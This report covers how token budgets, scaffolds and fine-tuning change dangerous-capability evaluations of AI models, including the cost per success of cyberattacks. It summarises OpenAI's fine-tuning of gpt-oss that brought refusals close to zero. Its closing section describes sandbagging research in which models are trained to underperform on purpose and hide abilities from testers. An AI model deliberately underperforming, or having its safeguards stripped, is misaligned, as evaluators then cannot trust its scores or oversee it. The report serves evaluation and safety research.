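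AISI adds a rule of thumb that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week's work billions. These numbers grow faster than the fitted relationship allows: if a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task should take at most hundreds of thousands. The rule of thumb is therefore too loose for setting a budget. The results for individual tasks are more reliable. For example, no model completed The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

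METR's own time horizons, which cover software work, may depend less on the budget. According to a review of METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the models had no time limit and a generous token limit, and failed only by submitting wrong answers. AISI and Irregular cite METR's results as a sign that gains at high budgets may not extend to all software tasks. McFadyen and colleagues likewise list METR's tests with Claude Code and Codex, two commercial coding scaffolds, among cases where gains were weak or absent. Other changes to METR's setup have made little difference. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with new tasks and testing software, and the results generally fell within the earlier margins of error.

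### Programming projects that take weeks

The largest budgets in published tests are for software tasks. In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research organisation Epoch AI built with METR, an agent must recreate an existing program without seeing its source code. The agent can run the original, read its documentation and check its own version against some of the tests. Epoch AI withholds about a third of the tests on average, so an agent can't succeed by memorising the expected outputs. It counts a program as solved only if the new version passes every test.

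Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced the MirrorCode benchmark in June and estimated that its hardest programs would take an engineer weeks to months without AI. Many software tests limit spending to between $1 and $10, even on tasks of this length. One MirrorCode run cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days without human help. In a more successful run, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI thinks this would take a person between 2 and 17 weeks. The best rebuilt versions of gotree failed one of 2,001 tests, so they did not count as solved.

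Even with large budgets, the models did not solve every task. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%, and that none solved any of the largest ones. Newer models have since appeared, so these scores are probably out of date. Failed attempts usually passed at least 90% of the tests, which suggests many were close. The models had probably seen some of the original code in training, but Epoch AI thinks memorisation does not explain most of the results, because agents rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of memorisation and failed on others that showed signs of it.

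MirrorCode shows that an agent can use a very large budget productively, but its published scores do not show how much each increase in budget improves results. Most attempts in the original paper had a budget of 1 billion tokens. The current leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens and seven days but uses fewer programs, so a difference in scores between the two could not be attributed to the larger token budget alone.

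*Agent in a Bottle* (October 2026) offers a more direct comparison. It asked agents to turn their own abilities into cheap tools that others could reuse. Each agent had 5 million tokens, and the scaffold stopped 21 runs for reaching that limit. The researchers repeated all 21 with the same stated budget but let the agents exceed it. Some agents did substantially better, so the limit had hidden some of their ability. But the tools still fell short overall, and other agents had produced poor ones without running out of tokens. The researchers attributed part of the problem to agents keeping poor track of their budgets, a weakness that a user can avoid by allowing more tokens.

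### Whether the gains run out

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, used public test results and found that extra tokens brought diminishing gains, and that scores levelled off past some point, in models from every half-year he examined. AISI, by contrast, found that all ten models were still improving on its capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million tokens. Ruiloba Portilla did the work on a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose governance team has proposed an international agreement to limit training compute. Such limits would achieve less if users could make up for them with inference compute.

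The success rates AISI measured rise by roughly the same amount with each doubling of the budget, so each gain costs more than the last. AISI therefore found diminishing returns too, and the remaining disagreement is over whether the gains stop.

Spending per task differs greatly between the two studies. Ruiloba Portilla's token counts appear to be totals for a whole benchmark, while AISI's are for a single task. His main example is GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, for which he discusses totals of up to 1.6 million tokens. That would be at most about 8,000 tokens per question, while AISI allowed 50 million for one hacking task.

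His curves also combine results from different models. For each range of token use, he averaged the ten best scores from whichever models had used that many tokens. If the models that use the most tokens are weaker, the line will flatten or fall at the end even if every model improves with a larger budget. When he compared settings within each of OpenAI's two open gpt-oss models, scores usually rose with more tokens. He also acknowledges that his data leave out repeated sampling, one of the main ways to spend a large budget.

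The type of task probably matters most. All four of Ruiloba Portilla's benchmarks consist of questions with graded answers, so a model gets no new information while it works. McFadyen and colleagues tested both this kind of task and tasks where the model does get new information, and they found a similar difference. On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within the usual budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, which Ruiloba Portilla also used, five of the six levelled off before 5 million tokens when they had no feedback. On TerminalBench, where a model can see what its commands do, none of the six did.

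*Interaction Scaling* (2026) tests the effect of method more cleanly, because it held the tasks and the model constant. Claude Sonnet 4 attempted 15 hard programming tasks using several methods, and the table gives its success rate at two small budgets.

| Method | 1,000 tokens | 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning without feedback | 60% | 73% |
| Best of several separate attempts | 80% | 78% |
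| One agent revising after feedback | 58% | 93% |
| One agent proposing and another reviewing | 62% | 91% |

At 20,000 tokens, the methods that used feedback reached about 98% or more, while the other two levelled off well below 100%. A tester who used only separate attempts would have seen a flat curve and might have concluded that the model had reached its limit. The exact percentages don't mean much because the test used only 15 tasks and an older model, but the difference between the methods is large.

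Feedback does not explain every case. Agents can run code on SWE-Bench Pro, yet their scores barely rose beyond 16 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that most unsolved runs there ended because the model kept submitting the same answer, so it evidently could not work out what was still wrong by running code. Results on cyber tasks also vary. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench, a set of offensive hacking tasks, rose with spending. On BOTS v1, which tests defensive security work, Claude Opus 4.8 got the best score at a relatively low cost, and more expensive runs did not necessarily do better. The BOTS v1 finding partly compares different models, so it doesn't show that a larger budget would not help a given model.

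Differences in tasks and methods therefore seem to explain most of the dispute. Ruiloba Portilla's results are a fair guide to what happens when a model answers exam questions in a single attempt, but they give little reason to expect a plateau in hacking tests at the budgets AISI uses. AISI's results also don't show that the gains continue indefinitely. A curve that is still rising at 50 million tokens could level off at 200 million.

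### What training compute is worth in inference compute

Ruiloba Portilla also estimated how much inference compute it takes to make up for less training. To score 70% on GPQA-Diamond, models trained with about 10^25 operations needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with a tenth as many operations needed 1.6 million. That is about 14 times as many tokens, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. His headline figure for the difference is 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25 and looks like an error.

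Either number is consistent with earlier work. He cites an estimate that a tenfold reduction in training requires 10 to 100 times as much inference, and Forethought's estimate is similar. Ruiloba Portilla found a factor of about ten on a test of reasoning over long documents.

These rates are for moderately difficult questions and may not hold for harder work. The larger of the two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained with about nine times the compute, gained roughly five times as much per extra token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming. On an easier benchmark, the smaller model gained more. If this pattern is general, a model trained with less compute would need increasingly large budgets to keep up as tasks get harder, and on some tasks it might never catch up. The training figures for most closed models are also outside estimates, which makes the exchange rate even less certain.

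### Whether Mythos Preview levelled off

AISI's publications differ on whether Claude Mythos Preview had stopped improving on The Last Ones by 100 million tokens. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, says that the model was still improving at that point and would probably improve further with more tokens. The model completed the whole 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. In June, McFadyen and colleagues listed it among the models that had levelled off before 100 million tokens.

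The two accounts concern different checkpoints, versions of a model saved at different points in its development. The June paper covers the newer and stronger one, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's count in May. A run can't improve once it has finished all 32 steps, so a stronger model's results may level off simply because more of its runs reach the end of the test.

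This doesn't fully settle the matter, because AISI included the newer checkpoint in its May post and still said that performance on its simulated networks would probably improve beyond 100 million tokens. AISI was referring to recent models in general, and it also had results from a second, harder network, which the newer checkpoint completed in only 3 of 10 attempts. McFadyen and colleagues used a strict test, treating a curve as level if it rose by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in budget, or about 0.3 points per doubling. With five runs of 32 steps, one extra step in a single run raises the average by 0.6 points, so their result should mean that no run got further between 50 and 100 million tokens. Presumably some had finished and the others were stuck. Five runs are too few to tell whether a stuck run would have recovered with another 100 million tokens.

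### Biology and chemistry

Many of the worst outcomes that safety testers worry about involve biological or chemical weapons, and these measurements are a much weaker guide there. HealthBench is the closest of McFadyen and colleagues' benchmarks to biology, and larger token budgets brought almost no benefit on it. But it tests medical conversations rather than laboratory work, and the models had no tools. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the lack of improvement could be due to missing knowledge, a grader that misses better answers, or an unsuitable scaffold. A second or third answer still often helped. The share of runs with at least one good answer was about 14 percentage points higher than the share whose first answer was good, although the noisy grading probably inflates this figure too.

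Extra tokens helped models trained with less compute catch up on GPQA-Diamond, which includes graduate-level questions in biology and chemistry. But these are multiple-choice questions with known answers and take minutes to answer, whereas an experiment can take weeks.

If the gains depend on good feedback, which AISI treats as an open question, extra spending would help with some parts of a project more than others. Writing software to analyse genetic data resembles the programming tasks in MirrorCode, so an agent could probably make use of a large budget. Advice on a laboratory technique is closer to HealthBench, where more tokens in a single run added very little. A tester therefore can't assume that a budget sufficient for one part of a biology project is sufficient for the rest.

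## Choosing whose budget to test for

How much a tester should spend depends on who might misuse the model. A lone amateur, a criminal gang and an intelligence service could afford very different amounts of inference on the same model. The tester has to pick an actor, estimate how much that actor would spend on AI, and work out how much of that could go to a single task.

### From an actor to a budget

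Computer security already has a scale that testers could use. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the American research organisation RAND, sorted attackers into five tiers by the people, time and money behind one operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprinted the tiers unchanged.

| Tier | Typical actor | People and time | Budget, up to |
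|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hobbyist hacker | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hacker | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicate or well-funded terrorist group | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million |
| 4 | State-sponsored group or intelligence agency | 100 specialists, a year | $10 million |
| 5 | A leading state, on a top-priority operation | 1,000 specialists, years | $1 billion |

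RAND drew up the tiers with the help of experts and treats them as points on a continuum. It designed them for attempts to steal a trained model, and each budget covers the whole operation, with AI as only one possible expense. A tester therefore also needs to estimate how much of the budget would go to inference and how many tasks that money would have to cover. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tier 3 gang spends a tenth of its $1 million on inference and needs AI to solve 20 hard problems. It has $5,000 for each problem, which pays for 500 runs at $10 each. If it needs help with only one problem, it can spend the whole $100,000 on it.

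The share of a budget that would go to inference is hard to estimate because AI could change it. If RAND's budgets include wages, a tier 4 operation has $100,000 for each of its 100 specialists, and most of the money would go to pay. An agency that replaced half of those people with AI agents could spend several million dollars on inference without increasing its budget.

Noam Brown's slides for the Stanford course CS224R (2026) give a figure of $10 million for a determined state. That is the whole budget of a tier 4 operation, but only 1% of a tier 5 budget. It seems a reasonable figure for a target that a state cares about a lot. RAND cites a 2015 news report for the claim that North Korea was putting $400 million to $800 million into cyber operations.

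States also have tools they have already paid for. RAND gives the example of a flaw in the Chrome browser that might cost $500,000 to buy or develop. A state that already has one can use it repeatedly without paying that price again, so its next attack costs far less. It would probably need AI for fewer steps, and could concentrate its inference budget on the steps its existing tools can't handle.

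A tester can justify spending more than usual even if the attacker they have in mind is not a state. RAND allows a hobbyist $1,000, ten times what Brown gives as the usual upper limit for a safety test. That would pay for five runs on Zero Energy at $168 each, the cost of a typical successful run. *The “Bubble” of Risk*, from Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), describes an adversary who could improve an agent's success rate on a set of hacking exercises by over 40% with only about $36 of computing time.

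### What a success costs

Testers have to compare an actor's budget with what it would cost to get what the actor wants. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes that testers report cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. If an attempt costs c on average and succeeds with probability p, the cost per success is c / p.

Irregular reports a leading model's results on two of Irregular's hacking challenges. The model solved one, which involved a misused cryptographic scheme, in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 per run, or $224 per success. It solved the other, which required moving through a network, in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 per run, or $965 per success. Irregular argues that testers should treat a challenge as practically solved when the success rate is low but the cost is manageable. This seems right for an attacker who can keep trying,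 and even a tier 1 budget would cover the average cost of a success on either challenge.

The $965 estimate is uncertain because it may rest on only a few successes. Irregular says testers usually make a few dozen or a hundred attempts, and one success in 24 attempts would give a rate of 4.16%. If that was the actual count, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 21%, and the cost per success from about $190 to $38,000. Four successes in 96 attempts would give the same rate and still leave a wide range.

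If a model never succeeds, there is no cost per success to report. Irregular asks testers to state how much they spent before stopping, because a task that remains unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one abandoned after $2. Testers can also use that amount to estimate roughly the lowest plausible cost per success. After n independent failures and no successes, a tester can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 3/n, so the average cost per success is more than about a third of the total spent. To rule out an average below $1,000 with that confidence, a tester would need to spend about $3,000 on failed runs of that one task. The result would apply only to the same model, scaffold and cap on each run.

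How many runs $3,000 buys depends on the task. An average run cost AISI about $10 under its 50-million-token cap, so $3,000 would buy about 300. In AISI and Irregular's joint study, Irregular's average cost per run was under $1 on easier challenges, up to $20 on medium and most hard ones, and close to $100 on a few of the hardest. For those few, $3,000 would buy only about 30 runs.

### Why the cost falls and then rises

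Cost per success also depends on when the tester stops each run. If the cap is very low, almost every run ends before the model can finish, and the tester pays for many failures to get one success. Raising the cap lets more runs finish, so the cost per success falls. Beyond some point, most of the runs still going are ones where the model has made a fatal error or met a problem it can't solve, and raising the cap further makes those failures more expensive.

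In this invented example, a tester runs one task 100 times under each cap. Failed runs use the full cap, and successful ones stop early.

| Cap per run | Successes in 100 runs | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 1 | $200 | $200 |
| $5 | 10 | $490 | $49 |
| $10 | 25 | $900 | $36 |
| $20 | 30 | $1,640 | $55 |
| $50 | 32 | $3,720 | $116 |

Raising the cap lowers the average cost per success as long as the extra successes cost less than the current average. Going from $5 to $10 brings 15 more successes for another $410, or about $27 each, below the previous average of $49. Going from $10 to $20 brings only five more for another $740, or $148 each, so the average rises.

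AISI and Irregular both found this fall and rise on sets of difficult challenges. In Irregular's network challenge, failures added a lot to the cost. Successful runs cost $7.15 on average, compared with $40.18 for all runs, so a lower cap might have kept most of the successes at a much lower cost.

AISI and Irregular suggest using the low point of the curve to get the most out of a test without overspending. The low point is a good estimate of what a thrifty attacker would pay, but it can mislead a tester who calculates it for a whole suite. If the cost per success for AISI's full suite were lowest at 10 million tokens, a tester who stopped there would miss the roughly 8% of tasks that the models solved only with a larger budget. It is safer to calculate a separate curve for each task with enough successes, and to keep raising the cap on unsolved tasks.

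### When an attack is worth the money

Suppose a run costs $10 and succeeds 5% of the time. A success then costs $200 on average, and an actor who cares only about money will pay if the result is worth more than that to them. But $200 buys only 20 runs, which have a 64% chance of including at least one success. A 95% chance takes 59 runs, or $590, by the calculation behind pass@k.

The $10 should include everything the actor spends on a run. If somebody has to spend an hour preparing each run and checking the result, and their time is worth $30 an hour, the cost per success rises from $200 to $800. Failure can be expensive too. If each failed run has a probability q of causing a loss L, such as servers that the attacker has to replace, the break-even value is

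(c + (1 − p) × q × L) / p

With a 1% chance of losing $5,000 after each failure, and no paid labour, the attack pays only if success is worth more than $1,150. Most of that $1,150 comes from the risk of being caught, so halving the price of tokens would hardly change the decision to attack.

Where labour and detection matter less, a lower break-even value lets attackers profit from more targets. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) notes that finding and exploiting a flaw has traditionally cost about the same however many people use the software, so attackers have concentrated on popular programs, where one flaw exposes many victims. Small and poorly maintained systems also become worth attacking if AI makes this work cheap. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* predicts that the cost of a successful attack will keep falling as models succeed more often or need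 fewer steps per attempt.

A weaker model can cost less per success than the strongest one. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026) reports costs on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 869 software vulnerabilities, for systems built on two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Its figures work out at about $53 per success with GLM-5.2 and $116 with the newer GLM-5.3, compared with $239 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The open models ran in a system designed for this kind of work, so the gap may owe as much to that system as to the models. All three figures divide the total cost by the number of vulnerabilities exploited, so they describe an attacker who would accept any of the 869 targets. An attacker who needed a particular one might pay far more or never succeed.

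These comparisons help a tester judge what a new model adds. If an actor can already buy a success for $53, a new model that achieves the same result for $200 makes little difference to them. If a new model cuts the price from $100,000 to $1,000, Irregular would count that as a real increase in risk, even if the model can't do anything that was impossible before.

### How quickly prices fall

A budget that is too small today may be large enough next year, because prices are falling. Estimates of the rate vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Ruiloba Portilla cites Epoch AI's finding that prices fall by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, with a median of 50, and an estimate by another analyst, Scher, that the price per token falls by a factor of 82.

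The price per token can be misleading if one model needs many more tokens than another to do the same work. Ruiloba Portilla therefore calculated a figure closer to the price of a completed task: the cost of running a fixed collection of benchmarks, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, with the cheapest model that reached a given score. This cost fell by a median factor of 73 a year. The weighted average was 32,000, which he attributes to the very high cost of o1 at the start of one of his trends. Without that trend, it was 27.

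*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) gives an example of a much slower price decline. GPT-4 cost $120 per million output tokens in early 2023. GPT-4.1, released about two years later, does about as well on many benchmarks and costs roughly one-fifteenth as much, so the price fell about fourfold a year. The table applies each rate to the $200 success.

| Estimate | Yearly fall | Cost after a year |
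|---|---|---|
| Price per token, GPT-4 to GPT-4.1 | about 4 times | $50 |
| Epoch AI, lowest | 9 times | $22 |
| Cost of running the index, without the outlying trend | 27 times | $7 |
| Epoch AI, median | 50 times | $4 |
| Cost of running the index, median | 73 times | $3 |
| Price per token, Scher | 82 times | $2 |
| Epoch AI, highest | 900 times | $0.22 |

None of these rates comes from long hacking tasks. On Zero Energy, the median cost of a run fell by a factor of about 2.5 from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, but this is a single task and the comparison does not give a yearly rate.

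The larger estimates also mostly describe newer and smaller models catching up with older ones. The price of a particular model may fall much more slowly, as hardware improves or its developer decides to charge less. Testers should therefore be cautious about applying a fiftyfold fall to the model they are testing. The fiftyfold rate is more useful for predicting when another model will offer the same ability at a price a less wealthy actor can afford.

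Even the slower estimates of falling prices are large compared with the gaps between RAND's lower tiers. After a tenfold fall, a hobbyist with $1,000 could buy as much inference as a professional hacker can buy today with $10,000. AISI also says that some abilities that are now too expensive for most people may become affordable. Irregular recommends repeating tests regularly, or reporting token counts along with dollar costs so that readers can apply current prices.

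### When high running costs limit misuse

High running costs might make a powerful model safer, since few people could afford to use it widely. The philosopher Toby Ord partly agrees in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025). He points out that if a model needs 100 times as much inference to reach some level of ability, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. Stealing the model would also be less worthwhile, because the thief would still have to pay to run it.

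He makes an exception for people who need high performance on only a few tasks, such as finding information that would help them obtain a chemical or biological weapon. At GPT-6 Astra's median cost of $429 on Zero Energy, breaking into 10,000 networks would cost over $4 million, while breaking into one would cost $429. Someone with only a few tasks could also use a weaker model and spend much more on each task, so more models could be dangerous in that person's hands.

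Ord suggests that a model trained with 10^24 operations might match one trained with 10^27 if it used 10,000 times as much inference. This roughly fits Ruiloba Portilla's estimates, which imply that making up for three tenfold reductions in training would take about 3,000 to 16,000 times as much inference. But he measured one tenfold reduction at a time, and he doubts that the trade-off holds across all three. Ord acknowledges that current methods often reach a plateau that no amount of compute can overcome, and that getting past it takes substantial research and engineering. An actor with money but no research staff may therefore be unable to get past it.

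High running costs also offer little protection against mass misuse that a cheap model can carry out. Puri estimated the computing power needed for disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns, basing their size on past cases. Nearly all of them could run on consumer hardware, and ten older data-centre chips, which sell second-hand for a few thousand dollars, would cover even his highest estimates. He assumed that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters would be good enough for these campaigns, which he admits nobody has fully shown. Ord's limit therefore applies mainly to harms where every attempt needs expensive inference.

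### What money does not buy

A larger token budget does not give an actor the skill to use it. Irregular notes that somebody who can't reproduce the tester's scaffold will face higher costs than the test suggests, while a skilled group with its own tools may face lower ones. RAND's tiers combine money and expertise in one scale, but an actor can have one without the other. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial that RAND ran for AISI with 157 participants between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of the participants had AI tools for a set of hacking challenges and half did not, and RAND grouped them by skill to see who gained most and on which kinds of task. A trial of this kind can measure how much AI helps people at different skill levels, which a test of the model alone can't do because the tester supplies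 the skill.

Even states have found expertise scarce. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, writes that attackers have struggled to assemble enough experts for sophisticated operations at scale, and to predict the effects of an attack with confidence. Agents might make up for some of the missing experts, but more inference may not help with prediction if the attacker doesn't know enough about the target's systems.

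Making biological or chemical weapons still requires someone to obtain materials and equipment and do the practical work. A model's advice may make this easier, but buying a thousand times as many tokens does not let anyone run a thousand times as many experiments. A tester who assumes that an actor's whole budget goes to tokens will therefore overestimate what the actor could do with the model in this field.

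Time also limits how an actor can spend money. GPT-6.2 Astra's 15-hour median run on Zero Energy cost about $11 an hour. At that rate, a single run lasting the full year that RAND gives a tier 4 operation would use less than $100,000 of the $10 million budget. A state would need to keep more than 100 such agents going at once to spend it all, so the test has to cover parallel spending as well as long runs. A hobbyist with several days could finish a few Zero Energy runs, either one after another or in parallel, but nothing close to the 19-day run on MirrorCode. The test should therefore apply the tier's time limit along with its budget.

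Detection matters most when the actor wants one particular target. Irregular recommends measuring cost per success for attackers who can try many targets, repeat failed attempts and face few consequences. A state trying to enter a specific live system may be able to risk only a few attempts, because one failure can alert the defenders or cause a political crisis. If it can risk only three attempts and each has a 5% chance of success, its overall chance is about 14%, however much money it has. More money helps this actor only if it makes each attempt more likely to succeed, so the tester should measure the success rate with a very large budget for each run.

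## What a determined user can change besides the budget

A test can allow the right budget and still underestimate a model, because a real user may have better tools or a better scaffold than the tester, or an altered copy of the model. How much a user can change depends on how the developer provides the model.

### What each kind of access exposes

Someone using a chat product controls little beyond what they type. A programming interface lets the user's own software send requests to the model, so the user can build a scaffold, add tools and start many runs. Some developers also let customers use the interface to fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples the customer supplies. Users have the most control when they can download the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because they can then run the model on their own machines and change whatever they like.

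| Access | What the user can change | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | Messages, and sometimes the reasoning level | Scaffold, model, filters and monitoring |
| Programming interface | Also the scaffold, the tools and the number of runs | Model, filters and monitoring |
| Fine-tuning interface | Also the model's behaviour, through further training | Which examples to accept, filters and monitoring |
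| Downloadable weights | Everything | Nothing after release |

A developer can't fully rely on the limits in this table. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) points out that fine-tuning interfaces usually screen for misuse but that researchers have readily got past the screening. Thieves or insiders could also take the weights of a model the developer meant to keep private. A tester should have at least the widest access the developer plans to give users. Testers should be most careful when the developer plans to release the weights, because it can add a filter to a chat product later but can't recall weights that people have downloaded.

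### Gains without retraining, as of 2023

Researchers were trying to measure what outsiders could add before reasoning models existed. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed published techniques for improving a finished model and sorted them into five kinds. To compare techniques across different benchmarks, they asked how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. If a model trained with compute C performs as well with the technique as a model trained with compute C′ does without it, then

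compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

A gain of 5 means the technique helped as much as training with five times the compute. The table gives one example of each kind.

| Kind of technique | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Answering questions with a web browser | more than 13 | about 0.01% | unchanged |
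| Prompting | Reasoning step by step | more than 9 | none | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | An agent with memory that learns from mistakes | more than 10 | none | about 80 times |
| Choosing among answers | A second model ranks 100 solutions | more than 26 | about 0.05% | 200 times |
| Better training data | Learning from a larger model's explanations | about 10 | about 2.5% | unchanged |

Three of these examples work partly by using more inference compute. The other two improve the model without making each use more expensive, so they raise the whole capability curve. A tester who measures the curve with a poor setup could therefore underestimate the model's capability at every budget.

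The techniques were also cheap compared with training a model. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute for training GPT-4 cost about $50 million. At that price, a technique that needs 1% of the training compute costs $500,000, and one that needs 0.01% costs $5,000, which RAND's professional hacker could afford. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers keep a safety buffer by applying protective measures before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous.

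Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. Many of their estimates are lower limits. For instance, a small model with tools beat one trained with about 20 times the compute, so the gain was equivalent to at least a 20-fold increase in training compute. Each gain also applies to a particular type of task. Developers have since trained step-by-step reasoning and tool use into their models, so an outsider adding the same techniques today would probably gain less.

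### What eight GPU-hours bought in 2025

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured such gains directly in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, the source of Princeton CITP's figure of over 40% for about $36. They imagined an adversary with a fixed amount of compute and only feedback from the tasks to work with, so the improvement could not come from a stronger model or a human expert.

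Wei and colleagues distinguish compute spent preparing an agent from compute spent while it works on the target. Before use, their adversary could fine-tune the model on its own successful attempts at practice tasks, or have the model redesign the sequence of steps the agent follows. During use, the adversary could make more attempts, allow more rounds of interaction in each attempt, or have the model revise its instructions after each failure.

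The model was Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open model from 2024. The main comparison used 90 capture-the-flag tasks from a contest for high-school students, with 54 for practice and 36 for the test. The unimproved agent had a 58% success rate in a single attempt. With eight hours on an H100, a data-centre chip, the best method raised this to above 81%, a relative gain of more than 40%, or about eight more of the 36 tasks.

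Revising the instructions after each failure worked best. This comparison favors revision because the original agent had one attempt at each task and the improved one had several. But revision also beat plain repetition over the same number of attempts, so learning from failures helped. Against a live target that allows only one attempt, an attacker would have to improve the agent beforehand, and Wei and colleagues found that this tended to take much more compute.

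Fine-tuning can also make repeated attempts less useful. Fine-tuning on just 33 successful attempts improved the agent on tasks it had not seen. Doubling the number of passes through those examples helped the agent solve the practice tasks on the first attempt more often, but its attempts became more alike, and it did worse when allowed many attempts.

The 40% figure is a poor guide to how much a 2026 system would gain. Today's best models would probably solve nearly all of these high-school tasks without help, leaving almost no room to improve. On harder tasks, they might gain less because they already revise their approach within a run, or more because they make better use of long runs. The price would also change, since the $36 covered rented hardware for a fairly small model, and a frontier model costs more to run.

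The conclusion that a test with one fixed setup gives a lower bound probably does carry over. It applies to closed models too, because anyone with API access can use four of the five methods, and only fine-tuning requires access to the weights or a fine-tuning interface. Wei and colleagues recommend that testers at least keep adding attempts and rounds until the results stop improving, and show that they have done so.

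### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning

Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make them. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company accepts that tests of an open model should cover the changes a malicious user could feasibly make. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for the larger model.

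They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software and at least $1 million of computing time, who could not train a comparable model from scratch. They relied mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and the training strengthens whatever earns a reward. One round brought refusals close to zero without harming the model's general abilities. They then trained it separately for biology, with a web browser and specialist data, and for hacking, with 264 capture-the-flag challenges.

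The model's biology scores rose substantially on many tests, partly because it no longer refused to answer and partly because it had become more capable. On OpenAI's four biology tests, it scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. In tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

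Training barely improved the hacking results. The gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and o3 did better. No model completed any of the simulated networks without hints. Most failures came from misjudging time limits, using tools badly or stopping too soon, and had little to do with hacking knowledge. The browser didn't help much. The model didn't use it in 74% of attempts and found something useful with it in only 4%.

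Extra inference compute made little difference. Taking the most common of several answers did not raise scores on the biology questions. On the hacking challenges, having the model choose among several possible next steps, or fine-tuning it on a stronger model's solutions, added at most four percentage points. Repeating the whole task helped more, but scores rose slowly with the number of attempts. Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to the results and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. They thought a wealthy attacker searching open-source code might be able to make that many attempts, but that the number would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

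OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached the High capability threshold in OpenAI's policy for either field. Wallace and colleagues also judged that releasing gpt-oss would add little to what other open models already offered. This second conclusion is fairly cautious because they didn't fine-tune the other models, which should have made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison.

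The study is weaker as an estimate of the worst case because the scaffold had only basic tools, the training sets were small, and the researchers did not restore the hazardous biology that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Such a test can also go out of date without any change to the model, because people can still download gpt-oss and use it with scaffolds that didn't exist when OpenAI tested it. A better scaffold might reduce some of its hacking failures, such as misjudging how long a tool may run.

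### Models that hold back

Some low scores come from sandbagging, in which a model performs below its ability in a test. Testers can't easily study this in ordinary models because they don't know what those models can do. Researchers therefore train a model to hide an ability they have already measured, then see which methods bring it back.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced a common way to build such models. They trained a model to do its best when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability by fine-tuning, without using the password. On tasks with long answers, a single good example often restored most of it, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Reinforcement learning often worked when they had no good examples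 but could judge the model's answers. They warned that fine-tuning may be unreliable when nobody can supply good examples, as could happen if a model's hidden abilities exceed those of its testers.

Detecting sandbagging is harder than removing it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose, and a team of testers had to identify those two. After 160 hours, the testers had classified only one of the five models correctly. They had wrongly flagged all three normal models as sandbagging. The other team had trained these models to have harmless quirks, such as using too many double negatives. After another 80 hours, with permission to train the models, the testers classified two correctly.

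Training on one correct example of the test task fully restored the hidden ability in every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved normal models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been holding back. For someone who only wants to know what the model can do, the higher score is the better estimate either way. Neither training on other tasks nor training the model to stop refusing worked reliably. Taylor and colleagues also caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that hold back for their own reasons.

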